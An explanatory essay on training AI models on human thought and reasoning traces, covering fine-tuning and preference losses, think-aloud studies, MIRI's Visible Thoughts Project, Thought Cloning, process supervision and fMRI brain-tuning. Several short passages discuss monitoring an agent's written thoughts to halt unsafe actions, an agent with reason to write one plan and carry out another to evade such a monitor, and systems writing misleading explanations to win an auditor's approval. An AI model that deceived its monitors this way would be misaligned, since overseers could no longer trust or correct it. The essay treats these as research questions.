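# Training AI models on human thought and human-written reasoning

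## What kinds of human thought can a model be trained on?

Human thinking leaves several kinds of record, and AI developers train models on most of them. Text is the most common. The others are people's judgements of a model's answers, what people say aloud while they work on a problem and, in a few experiments, recordings of their brain activity. Most of the debate concerns language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text and can then generate new text.

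Language models were originally trained to imitate human writing. More recently, developers have also trained them by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. This has worked well enough that it is no longer clear what models need human reasoning for, and human reasoning is slow and expensive to record. But some researchers hope that a model that thinks more like a human will be better aligned, meaning that it does what people intend and respects what they value.

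### How a language model learns

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model works through a vast body of mostly human-written text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reports in a public summary of training content that its model GPT-6 Astra learned from more than 10 trillion tokens of text. These included both human-generated text and synthetic text, which other AI systems wrote.

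Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't necessarily respond to the user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example in which the base version of Llama 3.1 continues an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to produce text about gambling legislation, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

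Supervised fine-tuning cures most of this. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses. It is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns to do what a demonstrator would do in the same situation. For one example, the quantity that training drives down (the loss) is, as Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, write it,

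$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the response, and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the response tokens before it. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss. A token to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Pretraining uses the same loss, as Lambert points out, except that in fine-tuning the tokens of the prompt do not count. Note that the sum treats every token of the response alike: it has no term that marks one sentence as the insight and another as a slip.

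Reinforcement learning does not need example responses. The model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics and programming, the score can be a checkable reward, which a program computes by comparing the final answer with the right one or by running the code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a version in which the model writes sixteen attempts at each question. Each attempt's weight is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four attempts are right (reward 1) and twelve are wrong (reward 0), the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The weight applies to the whole attempt, including any confused reasoning that comes before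 a right answer.

No program can check whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful. For such cases developers train a reward model, a model that learns from human judgements to predict how people would score a response. People usually see two responses and pick the better one. In the standard formula, which goes back to Bradley and Terry, the reward model gives the responses scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the probability that a person prefers A is

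$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores, and a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance. Training raises the probability of the choices people made, and reinforcement learning can then use the scores as its reward.

A reasoning trace is the written steps between a question and its answer, whether a person or a model wrote them. A chain of thought is a trace that a model writes before it answers, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write long ones. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the traces and answers of another, so any human contribution to that data is indirect.

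### Four kinds of human signal

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) sorts feedback by the form in which it reaches the system: labels, rewards, demonstrations and comparisons. That order suits an engineer choosing a training method. An order based on closeness to the thinking itself is more useful for finding out how much of a person's thinking gets into a model. Finished products, such as essays, solutions and computer code, are the furthest from the thinking. Reports of thinking are closer, and physical measurements of the brain are the closest. Judgements don't quite fit this order, because a preference or a rating comes from the judge's thinking, not from that of the person who solved the problem.

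A school problem shows the differences. A car drives out along a road at 30 km/h and returns the same way at 60 km/h. What is its average speed for the whole trip?

**Finished products.** The barest product is the answer, 40 km/h. It is enough for a checkable reward, and it carries almost nothing about how anyone reached it. A person who distrusts the obvious answer and guesses a rounder, lower number also gets 40. A polished solution contains much more:

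> Let the road be $d$ km long. The car takes $d/30$ hours to go out and $d/60$ hours to return, or $d/20$ hours in all. It covers $2d$ km in that time, so its average speed is $2d \div (d/20) = 40$ km/h.

A model can learn from this solution why the answer is 40 and why the length of the road doesn't matter. The writer has left out the search for the solution, including anything else they tried and how they thought of giving the road a length. A model may also learn a shortcut from many solutions of this type, such as the formula $2ab/(a+b)$ for two speeds $a$ and $b$. The formula also gives 40, but it gives the wrong answer if the car takes a longer road home.

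Most training data are finished products of human mental work. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience in AI safety, uses the image collection ImageNet to show how much such products can differ from the way people think. Researchers took nouns from a database of English words that linguists had spent years compiling, searched the web for matching pictures and paid people to check them. The best-known version has 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, 90 of which are dog breeds. Although people did all the sorting, hardly anyone thinks in these categories, so a model trained on them would probably not divide up the world as people do.

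**Reports of thinking.** In a think-aloud study, people say what goes through their minds while they work, and the researcher keeps a transcript. An invented report on the car problem might run:

> "Thirty and sixty, so halfway, forty-five. Hm. But it's slower going out, so it spends longer at thirty. Has to be less than forty-five. How long's the road? Say sixty kilometres. Two hours out, one hour back. Hundred and twenty in three hours. Forty."

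The report includes the false start at 45, the reason for dropping it, and the trick of inventing a convenient length for the road, all of which the polished solution omits. But the report establishes the answer for only one road length, and the speaker either assumes that other lengths would give the same result or doesn't notice that they would. It also leaves things out, such as what prompted the "Hm".

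Real transcripts are messier. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, asked 640 people to think aloud during the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The instructions told participants to try to say everything that went through their minds, and software checked every 20 seconds whether they were talking enough. Even so, the researchers discarded 1,240 of 6,400 trials, about a fifth, because the transcripts contained nothing relevant to the task. From the rest, they reconstructed which combinations people had tried and in what order. Final answers alone would not have shown that people who failed tried more operations than people who succeeded, or that people set a subgoal, such as looking for two numbers that multiply to 24, in only 9% of trials.

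There is some evidence that think-aloud transcripts help show how a person reached a decision, which is hard to infer from choices alone because many different mechanisms can produce the same choices. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) used language models to search for mathematical models of how individual people choose between risky options, first from their choices alone and then with think-aloud transcripts added. Adding the transcripts improved predictions on data that the search had not used, and changed the structural class of the resulting model for 69.4% of participants. The better predictions mean that the transcripts contained information missing from the choices, though they do not prove that the transcripts describe the thinking faithfully.

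Fine-tuning a language model on such reports trains it to reproduce the false start, "forty-five", just as it does the correction, "forty". If the developer cuts the false start, the transcript no longer shows someone noticing a mistake and recovering from it. Notes that people write for themselves as they work present the same problem, though a writer has more time than a speaker to tidy up.

**Judgements.** A teacher could go through the spoken report and mark each step. Lambert describes a common scheme for such step labels, with 1 for a correct step, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an incorrect one:

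| Step in the report | Label |
|---|---|
| Halfway between 30 and 60 is 45, so the average is 45 | −1 |
| The car spends longer at 30, so the average is below 45 | 1 |
| Say the road is 60 km long | 0 |
| Two hours out and one hour back | 1 |
| 120 km in three hours is 40 km/h | 1 |

A check on the final answer would give the whole report one good mark. The labels show where the error is, and a reward model trained on many such tables can score the steps of new traces. But the −1 doesn't include a reason, so the model has to infer from other cases that the mistake is averaging the speeds, not the arithmetic (45 really is halfway between 30 and 60). Making up a length for the road is the key step in solving the problem, yet it gets a 0 because an assumption is neither true nor false. Labels of this type grade whether a step is correct, which is not quite the same as whether it helps solve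 the problem.

Suppose a pupil reads two explanations, the algebra with $d$ and a plainer one that works through a 60 km road and warns against 45, and prefers the plainer one. Both end in 40, so checking the answer cannot separate them, but the pupil's preference can because it reflects what a reader finds helpful. A single choice between two texts still carries very little information. The pupil may have liked the warning, the concrete numbers, or simply the longer text; Lambert lists a bias towards length among the known problems of training on preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, treats each comparison as a noisy, partial observation of a hidden measure of quality, which may differ from one person to the next. Estimating that measure takes a large number of comparisons, which Lambert says many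 open research groups could not afford.

A model can be trained on physical measurements of the brain, which do not depend on the person finding words. The usual method in this field is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of activity in small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) describes how to train an existing speech model on recordings from people who listened to audio in a scanner. The researchers feed the same audio to the model, average its internal output, and add a small layer that converts the average into a predicted value for each voxel. They then train both the speech model and the added layer to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values. Because the usable voxels vary from person to person, they train a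 separate model for each participant.

If the person with the car problem lay in such a scanner, the record might include the moment of doubt behind the "Hm", which the transcript lacks. But it would consist of numbers for thousands of voxels, with nothing to mark where the person switched from 45 to 40. The signal is also noisy, so researchers need many hours of recordings from each person. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* puts the information rate of speech at about 39 bits per second, against roughly 7 for the best reported decoding of text from fMRI and 13 for decoding speech from electrodes in or on the brain. These figures come from very different tasks and are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that speech currently conveys more information per second for anything a person can put into words. The stronger case for brain data is that it might capture what people cannot easily explain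 or would rather not reveal, such as an intuition about another person or a hidden motive, but there is little evidence for this. The roadmap cites one attempt to fine-tune language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions, which found no effect, possibly because there was too little data.

### Four questions in one

Whether models should be trained on human reasoning is at least four separate questions, and answering one doesn't necessarily answer the others.

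One question is whether training on human thought helps models get more problems right. Reasoning isn't necessarily good training material just because a human wrote it. Chandra and colleagues found that small models often learned more from traces written by a larger model than from human-written ones.

DeepSeek-AI found that a model it had trained with rewards for checkable answers sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. For its next model, it added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

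Another hope is that human reasoning brings a model closer to human values. The car problem does little to support this, because the right answer is 40 regardless of what anyone values, and a model could learn every step of the report without learning anything about what people want. A model could learn more about values from the pupil's preference, though that preference mixes what the pupil needs with what the pupil happens to like.

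Safety is a separate question, because knowledge of how people think can be used to help them or to mislead them. A model that has learned that people jump to the wrong answer of 45 can warn a pupil about the mistake, or word a sales offer so that the customer makes the same mistake.

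## What do people hope to gain by training models on recorded thoughts?

People who propose recording thoughts mostly want to see what a model is about to do, and why, early enough to change it. Many also expect a model to learn more from thoughts and actions together than from actions alone. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) points out that a player who keeps pushing the same object in a game may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or sticking to a mistaken belief. A model trained only on the player's actions has to guess the reason for them.

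### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, offered $1.2 million for stories with the author's thoughts written in. It hypothesized that training language models to produce visible thoughts would make the models easier to understand. The training might also make them more capable, though that was not the goal.

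The stories were to be text role-playing games. A dungeon master describes a scene (the prompt), a player types an action, and the dungeon master retells the action as part of the story. A whole game is called a run. Before each prompt, the author writes down what a dungeon master would be thinking, which developers can read but the player can't. In MIRI's example, the player's character hears a shout on the first morning at a magical academy. According to the thoughts, the shout comes from Morven, an aggressive student of fire magic who has just found a zombie. The character's roommate, Lior, recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. In the prompt that follows, Lior says that it sounded like Morven and hopes the academy isn't about to burn down. The prompt doesn't mention the zombie, so a reader needs the thoughts to know that a zombie attack has begun.

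MIRI asked for thoughts about the world inside the story, such as who knows what, and about telling the story, such as what the player is probably wondering. Writers also marked facts to remember. They could record when they ran out of ideas and had to back up, like the false starts in a think-aloud report.

MIRI planned to retrain a large language model to work in two modes. It would predict the next thought from the story so far in one mode, and the next prompt from the story and that thought in the other. If this worked, an untrained observer could read the thoughts and predict where the story was going, and a developer who disliked the story could change it by editing a thought.

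Many alignment proposals assume that people will be able to read an AI's reasoning well enough to catch early signs of deception. Nate Soares, who led MIRI and wrote the announcement, had little hope for such proposals but wanted evidence on whether they could work. He chose storytelling because language models were already good at writing English paragraphs, and because an introspective author can often explain why a scene goes as it does.

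MIRI estimated that a run of 1,000 steps would be about 300,000 words long, mostly thoughts, and take a skilled author two months to write. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and another $1 million for a batch of 100. A researcher from EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models, objected that each run would fill about 600 pages, but models of the time could process only about 2,048 tokens at once. The organisers replied that long stories are easier to write per step, but agreed to pay for shorter ones in proportion. Another reader calculated that the $1 million prize came to about 3.3 cents a word, while most publications pay fiction writers 6 to 10 cents.

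By January 2022 MIRI had accepted a first partial run, of 266 steps. In March 2023 it withdrew the $20,000 prizes and set the rate for new runs at $10 a step. The project then closed, on May 31, 2024 according to MIRI's announcement of the project, or on May 31, 2023 according to its guide for writers. The later date is more likely, because the guide also has a notice from October 2023 that suspends the recruitment of new writers. Neither document gives a reason for the closure, or mentions a completed batch of a hundred runs or a model trained on one. Part of the project's purpose had also disappeared before it closed. Two months after MIRI announced the project, researchers at Google reported that sufficiently large language models would write useful chains of thought without new training data if the prompt included a few examples.

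### Thought Cloning

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) trained a model on thoughts. They started from behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a model learns to predict a demonstrator's next action from what the demonstrator could see. They argued that a model should also learn the demonstrator's thoughts, and that the internet already holds millions of hours of suitable material in videos of people talking while they play games or do other tasks.

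Their agent has two parts. At each moment, a Thought Generator reads the mission, everything the agent has seen and its earlier thoughts, and writes a new thought. An Action Generator reads the mission, everything the agent has seen and the new thought, and picks an action. Training minimises the two parts' errors together:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\, \alpha \log \pi_u(th_t \mid m, o_{\le t}, th_{<t}) + \log \pi_l(a_t \mid m, o_{\le t}, th_t) \Big]$$

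Here $m$ is the mission, $o$ the observations, $th$ the thoughts and $a$ the actions. The Thought Generator assigns the probabilities $\pi_u$, and the Action Generator assigns $\pi_l$. Hu and Clune set the weight $\alpha$ to 2, so a badly predicted thought adds twice as much to the loss as an equally badly predicted action.

They tested the method in BabyAI, a simulated world of nine rooms with coloured doors, keys, balls and boxes. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven patch of squares in front of it and cannot see through walls. A typical mission is to put a key next to the blue ball and then pick up the green key, which may require searching several rooms and unlocking doors.

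The data contained no real people's thoughts, although the paper's subtitle refers to learning "by Imitating Human Thinking". BabyAI comes with a hand-coded program that can solve any level. Hu and Clune ran this solver to produce a million episodes and used fixed rules to translate its internal states into sentences. For example, a plan to open a red door in order to look around became "open red door to explore". They also inserted occasional random thoughts and actions to imitate the noise in real recordings. They state that the data are synthetic and call the experiment a proof of concept.

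The success rates below are for new levels, averaged over five training runs.

| Agent | Parameters | Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 20.6 million | 1 million episodes | 91.2% |
| Behavioural cloning, enlarged | 83.9 million | 2 million episodes | 92.7% |
| Thought Cloning without the thought loss | 82.5 million | 1 million episodes | 65.5% |
| Thought Cloning | 82.5 million | 1 million episodes with thoughts | 96.2% |

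The agent without the thought loss has almost the same design as the full one, but nothing trains its "thoughts" to be words. I would not credit the whole 31-point gap between the two to the thoughts. The version without the loss did far worse than plain behavioural cloning, which has a quarter of the parameters, and its results varied widely between runs, so the design probably trains badly without extra guidance. The enlarged behavioural-cloning agent is a better comparison, and against it the thoughts cut the failure rate by about half, from 7.3% to 3.8%. The full agent's advantage over plain behavioural cloning also grew on levels longer or more complicated than those in training.

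Reading the thoughts helped Hu and Clune fix a fault in their method. At first they gave the Action Generator the solver's correct thoughts throughout training. In testing, the agent had to write its own thoughts, and it would settle on a wrong one, such as picking up a blue box, and repeat it for thousands of steps until time ran out, because it had never practised recovering from a mistake. They fixed this by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own during training. A developer who cuts the false starts out of human transcripts might have the same problem.

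Hu and Clune also checked whether the thoughts could warn of a dangerous action. After training, they declared some behaviour unsafe, such as touching anything red or picking up a ball, and halted the agent whenever its thoughts showed that it planned to do so. This prevented almost all the unsafe actions without changing the model, even when the forbidden action was to pick up the object required by the mission. But monitoring was easy here because the thoughts were stock phrases and training gave the agent no reason to write one plan and carry out another. An agent that scored better by evading the monitor would have such a reason.

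### Recorded and reconstructed thoughts

Developers have since trained game-playing agents on the speech of real people. *Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, describes paying people to play games and say what they were thinking at three or more key moments a minute. Software transcribes the speech, and a language model removes noise and makes the thoughts more logical. These edits would probably delete the "Hm" from the car problem, and perhaps the false start too. The developers then move each thought next to the later action it fits best. The system succeeded about twice as often as the previous best model on open-world Minecraft tasks, but it had trained on more than 500 billion tokens of many kinds of data, so this comparison doesn't show how much the spoken thoughts contributed.

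Other developers collect the actions first and add the words later. The players in *SIMA 2* (2025) reviewed their recorded games and described what they had been doing. For *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), researchers recorded people at their computers and had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write the thought behind each action. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) gives a model screenshots from before and after an action, along with up to a minute of later narration, and asks for the demonstrator's "inner monologue" in four to eight sentences. The monologue may therefore reflect the action's result, which the demonstrator did not know when acting. *Game-TARS* recorded thoughts live partly because its developers consider it nearly impossible to reconstruct accurately what someone was thinking.

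Live recordings are still scarce. Liu and colleagues' dataset, from October 2026, holds 144 successful runs by 64 people, whereas Hu and Clune generated a million episodes. The participants thought aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, so they had to discover both the rules and the goal. Liu and colleagues found 15 cases in which a player drew a wrong conclusion about how a game worked. In 11 of them the player later corrected it, which is the kind of recovery that Hu and Clune's first agents had never practised.

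### Supervising the process

Ought, an applied machine-learning lab, hoped to get readable reasoning without recording anyone's stream of thought. Its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* distinguishes training systems on final results from building them out of steps that people understand and supervise directly. *The spectrum* (2022), also from Ought, gives the example of deciding whether to take iron supplements. A process-based system would search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people with a low risk of bias, discard those that failed, and combine the rest. Developers could train a separate component for each step, using human demonstrations or feedback.

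Ought expected two benefits. Such a system could help with questions whose outcomes nobody can wait for, such as the effects of a policy over several decades. It would also have less incentive to make a bad result look good, because its training would not depend on the result. Ought applied these principles in Elicit, a research assistant that helps people review scientific literature. OpenAI later tried step labels in mathematics. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI hoped that supervising steps could make models both better at their tasks and better aligned, but noted that nobody knew whether the results would hold outside mathematics.

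Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a version that depends much less on readable thoughts. In his scheme, the system can reason unobserved for hours, as long as it has no contact with the outside world, and then suggests a step. A person judges the step before anyone carries it out, and training never uses the results. A system trained this way would get no reward for, say, acquiring money that later helped the project. The idea is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

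*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, a critique of Karnofsky's version, accepts that his scheme deals with this particular danger. But it describes the usual pitch for supervising processes as a mixture of a plan to check the written steps and a hope that nothing else important happens between them. It also predicts that a system trained to win an auditor's approval will write increasingly elaborate explanations, some of them misleading where the auditor cannot check. It further predicts that the method will make advanced systems much less capable than rivals trained without it.

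In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the London AI company Conjecture called for systems with limits that people could predict, as a simpler goal than an aligned general AI. It contrasted these with powerful end-to-end systems, which it called "Magical". Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because other developers were racing to build general AI, so outsiders had little to test. One commenter complained that the plan had no connection to other safety work and would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful; another thought that being so different was an advantage. Conjecture now presents the approach as a way to automate real workflows with AI built component by component, with a limited role for language models.

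### Do the thoughts produce the action?

People can reliably predict a model's actions by reading its thoughts, or change its actions by editing them, only if the thoughts help produce the actions. A reader of MIRI's announcement doubted that they would, because a model could learn to predict an author's thoughts by one mechanism and the story by another. The thoughts would then give no information about how the model came up with the story.

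MIRI's answer is in the announcement itself, which says that the thoughts should "play an active role in constructing the output". This is why the planned model would write the thought first and then use it as an input:

$$p(\text{thought}, \text{prompt} \mid \text{history}) = p(\text{thought} \mid \text{history}) \times p(\text{prompt} \mid \text{history}, \text{thought})$$

A model can write a thought before the story without the thought affecting the story. One can test for this by changing the thought and checking whether the story changes to match, and MIRI made this one of the project's aims.

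Training does encourage a model to use its thoughts, as long as they contain something useful. In the prompt where Lior names Morven, a model that ignored the thoughts would have to guess the name. If it gave "Morven" a probability of 0.001, that would add 6.9 to its loss. A model that used the thoughts might give the name a probability of 0.5, which would add only 0.7. A vague thought, such as that the player will be surprised, wouldn't reduce the loss in this way, and a model could learn to ignore it. The two people who wrote MIRI's sample run caught vague thoughts by taking turns. Neither wrote both a thought and the prompt that followed it, so they noticed at once when a thought was too vague.

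A model can learn to depend on its thoughts even if the person in the training data never had them. When Claude writes a thought for a click it has already seen, it can describe the click exactly, so training on the pair encourages a model to rely on the description. That may be enough for a developer who only wants some warning before the model acts, but it is much less useful for teaching a model how people reach decisions. Hu and Clune's data avoid this problem because the solver acted on the plans that the sentences describe. Nobody can guarantee that a person talking over a video is describing the thoughts they acted on, and Hu and Clune list false but persuasive rationalisations among the human flaws that a model might pick up.

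There is good evidence that Hu and Clune's agent used its thoughts. When they replaced its thoughts with the solver's, the agent succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest levels. However, the Action Generator also sees the room and the mission, so these can influence an action without going through the thought. The thought may also leave out the reason for a choice. From "Open red door to explore", an observer can learn what the agent will do next, but not why it chose the red door over the green one. MIRI accepted this limit from the start, since its project put no constraint on how a model arrived at its thoughts.

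Ought's design makes it harder to bypass the written steps. In its plan for answering questions, one component writes web searches, another picks out relevant extracts, and another turns longer answers into summaries. A component that receives only the text from the previous step has to work from it, and a person who finds a mistake can trace it back. Keeping the system this way is difficult. Ought conceded that retraining all the components together on the final result would almost always improve any single measure of performance, but would make the components lose their separate meanings.

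## How much of a person's thinking do reports and brain recordings capture?

A model trained on recorded thoughts can learn only what the record contains. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much of their own thinking people can report, and much of the disagreement stems from differences in when people speak and what the researcher asks them. Brain recordings are limited by slow scanners, and the ones researchers have used for training contain little problem-solving because they come mostly from people who were listening or reading.

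### Explanations after the fact

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known case against trusting people's accounts of their own minds in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argued that people may have "little or no direct introspective access" to the processes behind their judgements and decisions. In one of their experiments, shoppers were shown a row of identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no. A reason such as the knit couldn't explain a shopper's choice, because every pair had the same knit.

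According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make them, much as an onlooker would, rather than by recalling their own thinking. For example, someone might credit a pair of stockings' material even if its place on the table influenced the choice, because position doesn't seem like a plausible reason. On this account, people are often right about their reasons, but only when the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible. A model trained on such explanations learns people's theories about their choices, which may be useful, rather than a record of how they chose.

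Critics thought Nisbett and Wilson had claimed too much. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called their review of earlier research selective and argued that demand characteristics, the cues that tell participants what a researcher expects of them, could account for their data. For example, a shopper may feel obliged to give a stranger a sensible-sounding reason. The paper also disputed their inference that participants had no special access to their own thinking because their explanations resembled those of observers. The explanations would also match if participants knew the real reasons and observers guessed them. Other critics reanalysed a follow-up study by Nisbett, found clear evidence that people did have some access to their own mental processes, and suggested asking when they have it.

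These objections weaken the general claim about introspection, but they don't make the shoppers' reasons more useful as training data. A reason given out of politeness is no better a record of the choice than one the shopper sincerely believes.

### Speaking during the task

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports as data, as long as researchers collect them properly. In their account, a person who thinks aloud puts into words whatever they are paying attention to. If the thought is already verbal, like "thirty and sixty" in the car problem, saying it takes almost no extra work. If it's a mental picture, the person has to translate it, which takes time but needn't change what they think next. But if researchers ask for reasons, the person has to look for information they would otherwise have ignored, and this can change how they do the task.

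People should therefore speak while they work, or straight after a task that is too quick to talk through. The researcher should ask them to say what is on their minds without explaining it, and should avoid turning the session into a conversation. The stocking question broke most of these rules because shoppers had to give a cause after they had already chosen. They had probably never paid attention to position, so no report could have contained it. Ericsson and Simon could therefore accept the stocking result and still trust a good think-aloud transcript.

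Some direct evidence suggests that the timing of a report matters. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who spoke while making a decision produced more usable segments of speech than people who reported afterwards, and revealed more about the intermediate steps. Other psychologists have found substantial forgetting or invention in reports given afterwards, on every task they tried.

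The spoken report on the car problem meets the conditions fairly well. If a teacher asked the speaker the next day why they had made up a length for the road, the speaker might say it made the sums easier. This could well be true, but it is also what anyone else would guess.

A worked solution, written after the problem is solved, breaks nearly all the conditions. The writer already knows which steps led to the answer and is trying to convince a reader, which affects both the content of the solution and its order. The algebraic solution to the car problem starts by giving the road a length, $d$, whereas the speaker thought of a length only after rejecting 45. A writer may also add justifications that never came up during the search. These changes don't make the solution worse as mathematics, and they may not matter to a developer who only wants correct answers.

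The same caution applies to the players who described their recorded games for *SIMA 2*, although watching a replay presumably helped them remember.

### Turning speech into search steps

Classic think-aloud studies often had only one or a few participants, because somebody had to code every transcript by hand. Wurgaft and colleagues, whose 640 participants thought aloud during the Game of 24, automated most of this work. Each participant had ten problems, from easy to hard, and up to three minutes for each. Speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a short program that draws a graph of the search. The points in the graph are sets of available numbers, and the lines between them are operations. Suppose a player has to make 24 from 3, 3, 4 and 6:

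| What the player says | Operation | Numbers available afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Three threes, nine." | 3 × 3 | 4, 6, 9 |
| "Nine, four, six... no." | None (back to the start) | 3, 3, 4, 6 |
| "Six fours, twenty-four." | 6 × 4 | 3, 3, 24 |
| "And three minus three is nothing. Done." | 3 − 3, then 24 + 0 | 24 |

The graph preserves the false start and the order of the attempts. It can't represent a remark such as "There has to be some multiplication here", an example from the study, because the speaker hasn't picked any numbers to multiply.

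Software checked each graph for errors, such as wrong arithmetic or numbers that the player didn't have, and sent faulty ones back to the language model up to five times. To test the coding, two of the researchers coded 50 randomly chosen trials. They measured agreement by the number of changes needed to turn one coder's graph into another's, relative to the size of the graphs. All seven language models they tested agreed with the two researchers less than the researchers agreed with each other, though the gap was modest for the best models. Wurgaft and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also made the fewest errors. The researchers took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code their 50 trials. At that rate, the 4,947 usable trials would have taken 816 hours. Claude coded them all in less than two hours for $74.

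Thinking aloud could change how people solve problems, so another 60 participants played without instructions to speak. They solved 53% of their problems, against 49% for people who thought aloud on the same problems, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. They were also about seven seconds faster on average. The same problems were hard for both groups. These results fit Ericsson and Simon's view that speaking slows people down without redirecting their thinking. A meta-analysis of 94 studies that Wurgaft and colleagues cite also fits this view, though Ericsson co-wrote it. Comparing which problems were hard isn't a very sensitive test, because two groups could find the same problems hard and still search for solutions in different ways.

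The transcripts also suggest why people fail. Participants solved 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the rest, and 47% of those who failed a division problem never tried dividing. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that many failures come from not considering the right operation. That is probably right, but it assumes that people mentioned what they considered. A player who thought of dividing but dropped the idea without saying so would leave the same transcript as one who never thought of it, so a model trained on these transcripts couldn't tell the two apart.

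### Training a model on brain responses

Brain-tuning, or training a model to predict brain responses, used to require a separate model for each person. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained a single model on fMRI recordings from three people, who each listened to about 16 hours of autobiographical stories.

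Brains differ in size and shape, so the researchers first mapped all three onto a standard brain surface. They kept about 30,000 voxels in regions that process sound and language. The scanner took an image every two seconds. For each image, the speech model received the matching two seconds of audio plus the eight seconds before it, because blood flow responds late. As in earlier brain-tuning, an added layer predicts a value $\hat{y}_v$ for each voxel $v$. If the scanner measured $y_{i,v}$ in participant $i$, training reduces the error

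$$L_i = \sum_v (\hat{y}_v - y_{i,v})^2$$

for each participant in turn, using the same audio.

The prediction has no subscript $i$ because the model makes the same prediction for every listener. If a voxel measured 0.2 in one listener, 0.5 in another and 0.8 in the third, the best single prediction would be 0.5. Moussa and Toneva found that training on one person after another worked better than training on an average of their responses, possibly because averaging removes useful detail. Even so, a shared prediction favours what the listeners have in common, and differences in how one of them reacts to a story mostly count as error.

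To score the tuned model, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicted each person's voxel responses from the model's internal output, then tested it on a held-out story. The correlation between predicted and actual responses rose by up to 50% (a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 would be 50%). Predictions also improved for people whose data was not used for tuning. For them, the tuned model matched the original model's best score with only about a fifth of the usual recordings, which is a little over one hour of listening to stories per person instead of about six.

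This is a real saving for neuroscientists, but what it offers AI developers is less clear. The models had only 90 million parameters, and the researchers tested their wider usefulness on two tasks, predicting phonemes (the sounds that make up words) and classifying sentences by type. Brain-tuning improved performance on both, but with enough brain data it only matched a version of the model trained to predict the internal output of a language model, Llama 2. For these tasks, Llama 2's output was as useful for training as brain recordings, and much cheaper to collect.

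Brain data might still teach a model something about which meanings are similar. The added layer is simple, so predicting the brain response depends mostly on the model's internal representations. If two passages share few words but produce similar brain activity, training encourages the model to represent them similarly.

### Training a model away from brain responses

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested whether a language model needs this resemblance to the brain. They trained versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 to be worse at predicting brain responses but still good at predicting words. An added layer learned to predict brain images from the model's internal output, while a technique called gradient reversal adjusted the model to make that layer's predictions worse.

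The recordings came from two public datasets that are among the largest by data per person. In one, eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time, half a second per word, while the scanner took an image every two seconds. This produced 1,211 images per person, or 9,688 in all. In the other, six people read eleven stories, producing 4,028 images each, or 24,168 in all. Each image contains thousands of measurements, so these totals understate the amount of data. But everyone in a dataset read the same text, and the *Harry Potter* images cover at most about 4,800 words, a tiny fraction of the text in a language model's pretraining.

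For comparison, Merlin and Toneva trained control models in the same way but shuffled the order of the brain images, so the images no longer matched the text. They compared a pair of models only if both predicted words about equally well and the one trained away from the brain was clearly worse at predicting brain activity. Across more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and other aspects of language, the control models did better significantly more often. The effect varied between models, and the GPT-2 results were inconsistent on one of the two datasets.

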